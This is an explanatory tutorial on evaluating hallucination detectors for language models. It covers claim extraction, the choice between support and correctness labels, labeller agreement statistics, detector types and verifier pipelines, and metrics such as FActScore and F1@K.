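# How to test hallucination detectors against labelled claims

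## What a hallucination detector predicts and how a test works

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of what it writes is fluent, specific and wrong, which is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, and nothing in the wording of any one answer shows that it was a guess.

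A hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely each statement is to be a hallucination. A system might use these scores to choose which sentences to highlight for a reader, or when to decline to answer. To test whether the scores are reliable enough for such uses, we compare them with a set of statements that have already been labelled, by other means, as hallucinations or not.

### From a response to labelled claims

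*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with all the parts of a test. A language model is asked for a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin, and its response mixes true and false statements. A second model splits the response into atomic claims, each a single self-contained statement, and records which stretch of text each claim came from. One claim is that Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

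Each claim is then labelled and scored separately. A checking system looks up documents and assigns the label, which is "false" for the fellowship claim. The detector produces the score without access to the label or the documents. Han and colleagues have their detector output the probability that a claim is true, here 0.4838. It is more common to treat the hallucination as the "positive" case, the thing to find, as a medical test treats disease. The score is then 1 − 0.4838 = 0.5162, which means the detector rates the claim as slightly more likely to be false than true.

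Splitting responses into claims matters because long responses are rarely all right or all wrong. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a product description with nine claims, of which only the price is incorrect. A single label for the whole response would mark the eight correct claims as wrong too. Some tests label whole answers, which is reasonable when the answers are a sentence long.

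A label usually marks a claim as either hallucinated or sound. Depending on the test, "hallucinated" can mean that the claim is false or that a given source doesn't support it, so the same claim can get different labels under the two definitions.

Labellers also disagree. A test should therefore report how often two of them, working independently, reach the same label. The obvious figure is the share of claims on which they match, but two people who handed out labels at random would match fairly often too. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

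$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each labeller assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rate of positives. If one labeller marks a share $a$ of the claims as hallucinated and the other marks a share $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

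Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort the same 20 fetal heart recordings into normal and abnormal. One calls 6 abnormal, the other calls 9 abnormal, and they agree on 17 of the 20. So $p_o$ = 0.85, $p_e$ = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.33 / 0.48, or 0.69.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable figure for hallucination labels. Two annotators gave the same label to 271 of 300 model answers (90.3%), and kappa was 0.81. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.50, roughly what one would expect when nearly half the answers contain a hallucination.

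The correction for chance agreement lowers the score much more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 5 claims out of 100, and only 2 of their marks coincide. They still agree on 94 claims, which is a higher rate than 271 out of 300. But $p_e$ is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. Most of the 94% is agreement about claims that nobody would have questioned. Even when kappa is high, two labellers can share a mistake. Valjakka and colleagues point out that raters who all apply the wrong criterion will agree well with one another.

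### Where the scores come from

Detectors differ in what they take as input, and explaining the differences requires two terms, "token" and "hidden state". A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The year 2002, for example, might be two tokens, "20" and "02". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To compute those probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Hidden states don't appear in the output, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record them.

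Uncertainty measures use the model's probabilities or repeated answers, and they usually need no labelled examples. The simplest is the probability of the token the model actually wrote, where a low value is a warning sign. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the candidate tokens. For candidates with probabilities $q_i$ it is $-\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, which is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and about 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when two share it equally. An even split between "699" and "499" in the middle of a price therefore has the same entropy as an even split between "an" and "the", although only the first puts a fact in doubt. Dentan and colleagues set out to fix this problem. Another remedy is to look for disagreement among samples. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask the model the same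 question several times, group the answers that imply one another, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and compute the entropy over the groups. If the model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, the entropy is log 3, about 1.10, which is the maximum for three equally weighted samples. The entropy is zero if the model gives the same wrong birthday three times, so the method does not help with errors that the model repeats consistently.

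A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and learns from labelled examples. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state of a token, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight for each number in $\mathbf{h}$, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The probe adds almost no computation, because it only takes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed, and it can score each token as it appears. The token scores must then be combined into a claim score, and the result depends on the rule used. If a stretch of text has token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, its score is 0.8 under the maximum, which Obeso and colleagues use for names, dates and other entities, but about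 0.37 under the mean. Han and colleagues need no such rule, because they pass each finished claim through a model again and read the hidden state at a single token. That model need not be the one that wrote the text, so a probe on a small open model can score the output of a closed one.

A hazard model estimates the probability that the first hallucination of a response occurs at a given token or claim, given that none has occurred before. This probability is called the hazard. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to the round of a conversation in which a model first gives a wrong answer. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, estimated the rate per token on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators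 marked the hallucinated stretches. A hallucinated token followed a sound one with probability 0.0044, or about once in 230 sound tokens. This count includes the starts of later stretches as well as the first, so it only approximates the hazard. One reason to single out the first error is that errors tend to cluster. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported, and the factor grew with the size of the model. A hazard model can read the same entropies or hidden states as any other detector, but it predicts a different quantity and so needs a different test. Itkin judges a monitor by how many tokens pass between the first hallucinated token and the alarm.

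Unlike all of these, a verifier retrieves evidence about a claim from a search engine or a document collection, then returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. Verifiers such as FActScore and SAFE can catch an error that the model would repeat with full confidence every time, provided the evidence exists and the search finds it. But they take time and money. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a language model, and that is too slow for text that a user is reading as it streams.

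In many tests the verifier also supplies the labels. Han and colleagues train and score their probes on the verdicts of retrieval-based verifiers, and treat those verdicts as correct. This is practical because paying people to check every claim in a large collection would be too expensive. But when the verifier is wrong and the detector is right, the test counts an error against the detector. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the verifier's verdicts, which are close to the truth only if the verifier is accurate.

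### Comparing scores with labels

Suppose a response contains ten claims. A detector gives each one a probability of being false, and a careful labeller finds that three of them are false. The table lists the claims by score, which may differ from their order in the response.

| Claim | Predicted probability of being false | Label | Flag at threshold 0.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | true | no | true negative |
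| 2 | 0.10 | true | no | true negative |
| 3 | 0.15 | true | no | true negative |
| 4 | 0.20 | false | no | false negative |
| 5 | 0.30 | true | no | true negative |
| 6 | 0.35 | true | no | true negative |
| 7 | 0.45 | true | no | true negative |
| 8 | 0.60 | false | yes | true positive |
| 9 | 0.70 | true | yes | false positive |
| 10 | 0.90 | false | yes | true positive |

The detector flags a claim when its score is at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags claims 8, 9 and 10. Claims 8 and 10 are false, so they are true positives. Claim 9 is true, so it is a false positive, or false alarm. Claim 4 is false but is not flagged, so it is a false negative, or miss. The other six claims are true and are not flagged, so they are true negatives.

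In terms like "true positive" and "false negative", "true" and "false" describe whether the detector was right, not whether the claim is true. A true positive in this example is therefore a false claim that the detector flagged.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.8, the false alarm on claim 9 disappears, but the detector now misses claim 8 as well as claim 4, so it catches only one of the three false claims. At 0.2, it catches all three but raises four false alarms. No threshold separates the false claims from the true ones, because claim 4 is false but scores below four true claims. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm may waste a minute of a reader's time, while a miss in a medical answer may do much more harm.

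The ten scores are probabilities, so 0.5 is a natural threshold to start with. Many detectors produce scores that are not probabilities. For example, an entropy of 0.69 does not mean a 69% chance of error, and entropy over many candidates can exceed 1. The threshold for such a score has to be chosen using data other than the claims in the test.

### What a tester has to decide, in order

Earlier choices limit later ones, and choices made after seeing the results tend to make the detector look better than it is. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) fixed their comparison rules, including how much loss they would tolerate in a baseline, before they used the true labels in their formal analysis. The decisions come in roughly this order.

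1. What counts as a hallucination: a false claim, or one without support. This includes what to do with answers that commit to nothing. Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators to treat "I am not sure" as sound. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), uncertainty-based detectors pick out such answers more readily than they pick out real hallucinations, so a detector can look good merely by spotting them. The paper's advice is to report them separately.
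2. What the unit is (token, claim or whole response), who or what does the splitting, and whether the detector has to find every hallucination or only the onset of the first.
3. Who supplies the labels, and how to audit them. If a program does the labelling, Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking it first against a small set that people have labelled by the intended criterion.
4. Which prompts and which models the responses come from, and which of them stay out of training and threshold-setting altogether.
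5. What the detector may read. Li and colleagues use a division into black-box methods, which see only text, gray-box methods, which also see token probabilities, and white-box methods, which see hidden states. A user of a closed commercial model may have only the text.
6. Which simpler methods the detector has to beat, given the same access and the same claims.
7. Which measurements answer the practical question. Someone who will check the twenty most suspicious claims by hand needs a good ranking at the top. Someone who shows the probabilities to users needs them to match how often claims turn out false, and someone who wants to interrupt a response needs the alarm to come early.

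## Deciding whether the label means false or unsupported

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the test's reference answer is "Paris". The model writes "Paris, on the Seine", which is true, but the reference doesn't mention a river. Labellers checking for false statements will pass the answer, while those checking for statements the reference doesn't support will mark it as a hallucination. Both groups record a 0 or a 1, so nobody can tell from the labels alone which rule they followed.

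### The two criteria

Valjakka and colleagues write the two rules as formulas. Let $a$ be an answer, $\text{claims}(a)$ the claims in it, and $R$ the reference. $R \models c$ means that $R$ gives sufficient evidence for the claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that $R$ contradicts it. The evidence-support criterion, which they call reference faithfulness, is

$$y_{\text{support}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \not\models c\big]$$

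and the factual-correctness criterion is

$$y_{\text{correct}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \models \neg c \ \lor\ (\text{specific}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c))\big]$$

The expression $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1, meaning a hallucination, when the condition inside holds, and 0 otherwise. A claim is specific if it gives a checkable detail such as a name, date, number or place. It counts as true if the annotators judge it true, using outside sources when the reference doesn't settle the question. An answer fails on support if any of its claims lacks backing in $R$, but it fails on correctness only if a claim contradicts $R$ or is both specific and untrue. A test that labels claims one at a time can use the same formulas with a single claim in place of the answer.

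Valjakka and colleagues distinguish four cases, which the question about France can illustrate.

| Answer (reference: "Paris") | Support | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | sound | sound |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| "Lyon." | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| "Paris, on the Seine." | hallucinated | sound |

The criteria disagree only in the last row. If the reference is accurate, it cannot support a false claim, so every claim that fails on correctness also fails on support. The extra failures under the support criterion are claims that are missing from the reference but not false. Most of these are true additions, and a few are remarks too vague to check, such as "Paris, which everyone loves".

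This pattern doesn't hold when the answer key is wrong. If the key wrongly gave "Lyon", the answer "Paris" would contradict it and fail under both formulas. So even the correctness criterion, written this way, depends on an accurate answer key.

### How far the labels move

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, producing 900 question-answer pairs. One annotator labelled all 900 for correctness. A second independently labelled 300 of the pairs, and the agreement between the two gave the kappa of 0.81 mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88).

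Seven language models then served as judges and labelled the same answers. One version of their instructions defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and ruled out outside knowledge. Another version applied the correctness criterion and stated that a claim being absent from the reference is different from the reference contradicting it. The table gives kappa between the human labels and those of four of the judges. Each cell lists the values for answers by Llama, Gemma and Mistral, in that order.

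| Judge | Support instructions | Correctness instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306, 0.240, 0.021 | 0.779, 0.766, 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530, 0.498, 0.194 | 0.756, 0.770, 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712, 0.740, 0.693 | 0.764, 0.764, 0.706 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370, 0.227, 0.278 | 0.303, 0.470, 0.218 |

A kappa of 0.021 means that GPT-5.4's labels were almost worthless as a measure of correctness. The human annotator found 153 hallucinated answers among Mistral's 300. GPT-5.4, which checked whether the answers were supported, flagged all 153 and also 144 of the 147 sound ones. A detector that flags every answer would therefore have a precision of 99% against GPT-5.4's labels, but only 51% against the human labels.

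GPT-5.4 arguably followed its instructions, since a one-word reference supports very little of a paragraph. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instructions but was far more lenient, raising 27 false alarms on Llama's answers compared with GPT-5.4's 110. Two strong judges can therefore apply the same written criterion quite differently. Valjakka and colleagues did not find out why these two differed.

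A weak judge can mislabel answers even when the criterion is clear. Llama-3-8B passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition. But it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations among Mistral's real answers under the correctness instructions.

The most literal version of the support criterion did worst. Valjakka and colleagues used a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another to check whether each answer followed from the reference. Its kappa was 0.053, 0.025 and 0.049 on the three sets of answers, and 468 of its 474 errors were false alarms. They also tried the threshold that worked best on the test answers, which gives the method an unfair advantage, and kappa still did not exceed 0.395. Several published tests of detectors label answers by comparing them with a reference answer, often by counting shared words, and Valjakka and colleagues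 class these as support labels.

The correctness instructions were also longer, with a decision tree, so the improvement could have come from the format. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the support prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers. These are the kappas:

| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
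|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from support to correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with short prompts and by 0.434 with structured ones. Adding structure to the correctness prompt raised kappa by only 0.025, and adding it to the support prompt lowered kappa.

Another experiment tested whether true additions cause the false alarms. A language model shortened 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound, deleting everything except the part that answers the question. For example, an answer about the River Yarra lost its remark that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Human auditors rejected two of the shortened answers. On the remaining 138, GPT-5-mini with the support prompt had a false positive rate of 52.9% before the cuts and 23.2% after them. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed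 to flagged.

This is good evidence that elaboration contributes to false alarms, but the size of the effect is less certain. The cuts shortened the average answer from 48.4 words to 15.6, and judges disagree with the human annotator more on long answers even when the judges are checking correctness, so some of the drop may come from length alone. Elaboration is also not the only cause, since 23.2% of the shortened answers still drew a false alarm.

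The study has other limits. Its human labels target correctness, so a judge given the correctness rule should agree with them better. The study therefore measures how much the choice of criterion matters, but doesn't show that correctness is the better choice. The gap would probably be smaller with longer references, which leave less room for true additions. The answers came from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 258 of the 900 were cut off at a length limit. The main results rest on one annotator's labels. Nobody recorded how often the annotators had to look beyond the reference, which are the cases where the criteria can differ.

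### When support is the right target

Valjakka and colleagues accept support as a standard for tasks in which the model has to work from a given text, such as summarizing an article or answering from retrieved documents. In these tasks, the user wants to know what the text says and can go back to it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) makes this idea precise. Roughly, a sentence $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if an ordinary hearer would agree with the statement "According to P, s". A sentence can therefore be attributable even if $P$ is wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of labelled summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that repeats this is supported but false, while one that calls water odorless is true but unsupported.

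In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) label unsupported statements as hallucinations even when they may well be true. They reason that a model makes errors relatively often when it adds details from memory, partly because its knowledge can be out of date, so applications built on retrieved documents usually instruct it not to. For example, if a restaurant's record doesn't mention credit cards and the model writes that the restaurant takes them, they label the statement a hallucination because the model had no basis for it.

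They also attach a flag, "implicit_true", to unsupported passages that may be true, so that others can apply a different rule. The flag appears on 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated passages, or 13.5%. The share is 8% in summaries and 29% in answers to questions. A tester who judged passages by correctness instead of support could therefore lose more than a quarter of the hallucinated passages in question answering. The tester would still need to check each passage, because the flag means only that a passage may be true. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) handles the flag well by counting flagged passages as failures in its main analysis, then removing them in a second analysis to see whether the results change.

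Support labels are also easier to produce, since the labeller needs only the source. But a supported answer can still be poor. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) found that some answers fully supported by the evidence still got low ratings for the quality of their information.

### When correctness is the right target

If a user asks a general question and supplies no document, the answer has no source text to be faithful to. The reference answer exists only for testing and the user never sees it, so the natural target is correctness. This is also fairer to a detector that reads only the question and the model's hidden states, because it has no information about what the reference answer leaves out. Search-based pipelines fall between testing for correctness and testing for support, since they often treat a lack of support in the search results as a sign that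 a claim is false.

How much the choice matters depends on how often unsupported statements are true, which varies by writer. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. In 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. These facts were presumably correct, but the journalists had put them in the opening sentence and not repeated them below it. By contrast, over 90% of the material that summarization systems of the time added from outside the article was false, so labelling those systems' output for support or for correctness would have given almost the same labels.

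That is no longer a safe assumption. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) reported in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much of the unsupported content in summaries was true. Bao and colleagues label additions "benign" if they go beyond the passage but agree with world knowledge, "unwanted" if they contradict the passage or are baseless, and "questionable" if people may reasonably differ about them. Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49% contained something unwanted, which put it fourth of ten models. With benign and questionable additions included, the figure was 84% and the model fell to seventh. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues picked unusually hard cases, namely summaries on which existing detectors disagreed.

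In the same collection, the criterion shifts within a single test. Bao and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of support, but when they score detectors, they count only unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. A summary with nothing worse than a benign addition therefore counts as sound, and a detector that strictly checks support will receive a false positive for flagging it. The detectors they tried had balanced accuracies near 50%, which is what guessing gives. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed.) The selection of hard cases explains at least part of this result, and it is unclear how much the mixed criterion contributes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a much higher 84.0% on these labels, with the model o3-mini-high as judge.

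### Two label values or three, and "cannot be determined"

A source can back a claim, contradict it or leave it open. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) uses "intrinsic errors" for claims that contradict the source and "extrinsic errors" for claims that the source leaves open. It notes that the usual metrics do not separate the two. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) contrasts a yes-or-no judgement of attribution with the AttrScore scheme, which also separates claims that contradict the source from claims that go beyond it.

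Under the support criterion, an open claim fails. Under the annotation protocol in *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for building and assessing retrieval systems, a statement counts as unsupported if the context contradicts it, if the context provides too little evidence for it, or if it needs outside knowledge to back it up. Even so, a small convention can change many labels. Some of the business records in RAGTruth have empty fields, and models often treat an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues treat it as unknown, so they label the resulting statements as hallucinations. These made up 209 of the 354 hallucinated passages in GPT-4's business descriptions, so the opposite convention would have cut its total by more than half.

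Under the correctness criterion, if the source doesn't address a claim, the labeller has to look elsewhere. If the labeller still can't tell whether the claim is true, it should be labelled "undetermined", because either other label would be a guess. The tester should report how many undetermined claims there are and whether they affect the result. Suppose a detector flags 150 claims, of which 80 are false, 40 are true and 30 are undetermined. Its precision is 67% if we leave out the undetermined claims, 73% if we count them as hallucinated and 53% if we count them as sound. If one detector beats another under all three treatments, the undetermined claims don't matter much. Otherwise, they need further checking.

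*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) separates corrupted examples from unsupported ones. Each of three raters could answer yes or no, or flag an example as corrupted. The dataset excluded examples that at least two raters flagged, but kept a "no" for lack of evidence as a "no".

The most flexible arrangement is for labellers to record whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open, and, for open claims, whether outside evidence shows the claim to be true or false. If the source is accurate, a tester can compute either binary label (false or unsupported) from these records and score the detector against it. The tester can't recover this detail if labellers record only a binary label.

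Finer labels take extra work and reduce agreement between labellers. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that allows more than two labellers. Alpha was 0.748 for the clear categories, consistent and unwanted, but fell to 0.679 when they merged benign with consistent, and to 0.58 when they added questionable as a third category. This is a reason to keep the main score binary and to fix the rule for merging labels in advance.

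### Writing the criterion down

The criterion needs a definition as well as a name, because the names vary in meaning. In *HalluScore* (2026), annotators label factuality and faithfulness separately, but they fail an answer on faithfulness if it misinterprets the question. If an otherwise sound answer contains a partly inaccurate detail, they label the answer "no hallucination" and write out the faulty passage, whereas Valjakka and colleagues would fail the whole answer.

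A written rule can also contradict itself. *CrossHallu* (2026) defines a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect, fabricated or unsupported relative to the question or reference, and as faithful if it is accurate and relevant. If the reference says only "Paris", the answer "Paris, on the Seine" fits both definitions, because the added detail is true but unsupported. A model judge and human annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 under this rule, which shows that they interpreted it similarly but not whether they counted true but unsupported details as hallucinations.

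So before anyone labels anything, the tester should write down what a claim is checked against, whether labellers may use outside sources, and what happens to true additions, vague remarks and claims that nobody can settle. If the label covers a whole answer, the rule also has to say whether one bad claim is enough to fail it. For summaries, this might read:

> A claim is hallucinated if the article neither states it nor directly implies it, even if it is true. Use only the article.

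For general questions:

A claim is hallucinated if it contradicts the reference or gives a specific detail that outside sources show to be false. A claim is sound if it adds a true detail that the reference lacks, or if it is too vague to check. A claim is "undetermined" if the sources do not settle it. We leave undetermined claims out of the main analysis, and also report the results with them counted as hallucinated and with them counted as sound.

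Every labeller, human or model, should then try the rule on a few answers like "Paris, on the Seine". If they disagree, the rule needs rewording before the real labelling starts.

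## Labelling claims by searching for evidence

Once the criterion is written, people or software must apply it to thousands of claims. Many tests use a verifier, which is a pipeline of several steps. A mistake in an early step often shows only as a wrong verdict at the end, so it helps to know how each step usually fails.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a model's biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson includes the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986, a truly inspiring feat." Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the medal claim as an example of a false statement that can look true out of context.

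The pipeline first extracts claims. It could keep the medal, the event and the year in one claim or split them into three, and there is no obvious point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans could yield the claim "California exists". Real extractors split almost as finely. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, show SAFE splitting one description into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Runs of trivial or overlapping claims are a sign of over-splitting. Trivial claims are nearly always true, so they lower the base rate of errors, and overlapping claims can cause a single error to be counted several times.

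Extractors also distort and omit information. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot and used GPT-4o to check the output. VeriScore, the pipeline of Song and colleagues, produced claims that followed from the source text 99.2% of the time but covered only 56% of its checkable details. The figures for SAFE were 96.6% and 87%. Omissions don't show up in the verdicts, so someone has to reread the response to find factual passages that have no claim.

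The next step makes each claim understandable on its own, so "She" becomes "Ann Jansson". The name alone may not be enough, because if the search returns a page about an athlete with the same name, the page will seem to confirm the medal even if the claim is false. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. But if the pipeline also adds her birth date and club, a page has to confirm those too before it counts as support, so a true claim can fail.

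Gunjal and Durrett measured the second problem using artificial evidence articles that supported a claim's core fact but left out a detail that the rewriting had added. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of claims switched from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with SAFE's stricter prompt. They judged 72.5% and 43.8% of these cases, respectively, to be real faults, or about 9.7% and 1.7% of all claims. To test for missing context, Metropolitansky and Larson added as much context as possible to each claim, searched again and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extractor. Some of those changes may be noise, because the second search can return different pages for reasons unrelated to context.

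The pipeline should then drop claims that nobody can check, such as "a truly inspiring feat". Otherwise, it will find no support for the opinion and label it a hallucination. Metropolitansky and Larson compared extractors' output with human labels of whether each sentence contained a factual claim. SAFE's extraction prompts produced claims from 93.5% of the sentences that contained no factual claim. VeriScore did so for only 2.1%, but it also skipped 32% of the sentences that did contain one. SAFE later runs a relevance check to remove unsuitable claims, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed checkable ones. The detector is never tested on dropped claims, so the test becomes easier if those are the difficult ones. Testers should report how many claims they dropped and read a sample of them.

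The pipeline next searches for evidence about each claim. FActScore checks a biography against a single Wikipedia page, so it can miss evidence on other pages. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this but Flaherty's page doesn't, so the verdict is "unsupported". You can recognise this failure by an unsupported verdict whose evidence doesn't address the claim.

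Evidence about the wrong person or thing is harder to spot because it looks relevant. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) sorts 250 errors made by its fact-checking system by cause. Retrieval failures, mostly pages about the wrong entity, were the largest group. The system was more confident in these errors than in any others, so filtering out low-confidence verdicts would not remove them.

After retrieving evidence, some pipelines label the claim using an entailment verifier, a model trained to classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Dixit and Pandey pair the claim with each retrieved passage, take the highest support score and the highest contradiction score across passages, and apply thresholds of 0.60. Because they use only the highest scores, one wrongly scored passage can change the label. Other pipelines prompt a general model with the claim and the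 evidence.

Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, compared the two approaches in SciHal, a competition on claims about research literature. Three small entailment models voting together reached an F1 of 0.60 (a combination of precision and recall, averaged here over the three verdicts). DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt reached 0.49 and GPT-4o 0.43. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 0.44 when it had to split each claim into parts first, because it rejected whole claims over one unsupported detail where the annotators had accepted the general meaning. Schopf and colleagues also found near-identical cases with different labels, so the trained models may have scored higher partly because they learned the annotators' habits.

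An "unsupported" verdict usually means that the evidence was inconclusive, not that it contradicted the claim. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the rest. If a pipeline labels both of the last two groups "unsupported", as VeriScore does, the evidence contradicts only 9 of the 144 claims with that label.

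If the detector scores tokens, the verdict on each claim must be mapped back to the words of the response. Exact matching fails badly when claims have been rewritten. For example, the rewritten claim "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" appears nowhere in the response. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared the claims and labels of two pipelines and found 23.7% agreement when the wording had to match exactly, but 71.6% when a model compared meanings.

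Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, had this problem with 6,953 claims that people had extracted from long responses. They searched for sentences similar in meaning, then had GPT-5.1 check whether each sentence implied the claim, and ended up with 5,020 labelled sentences. Two annotators agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% and 95.2% of 500 pairs. This method finds the sentence a label belongs to but doesn't identify the specific words, so in the Jansson example "inspiring" would carry the same label as the medal.

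### Scores built on the verdicts

The two best-known measures date from 2023 and 2024. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, take the share of a response's atomic facts that a knowledge source supports. For a response $y$ with facts $A_y$ and a source $C$,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. The formula weights every fact equally and relies on the assumptions that the source doesn't contradict itself and that whether it supports a fact is beyond dispute. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. When people labelled the facts, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

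A model can raise its FActScore by writing less or by declining difficult questions. The measure that came with SAFE in 2024 adds a form of recall to discourage this. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in a response, $N$ the number of all its claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

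with $F_1@K = 0$ when $S = 0$. Three invented responses show how much depends on $K$.

| Response | Claims | Supported | $P$ | $R_{20}$ | $F_1@20$ | $F_1@5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Response A ranks last when a complete answer needs 20 facts and first when it needs 5. Later work sets $K$ in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims across models, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Rajendhran and colleagues changed the recall term to $\min(N/K, 1)$, which gives credit for unsupported claims too. A response with 20 claims, 5 of them supported, scores 0.25 under the original formula with $K = 20$ and 0.40 under theirs. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare,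 even when both report $F_1@K$.

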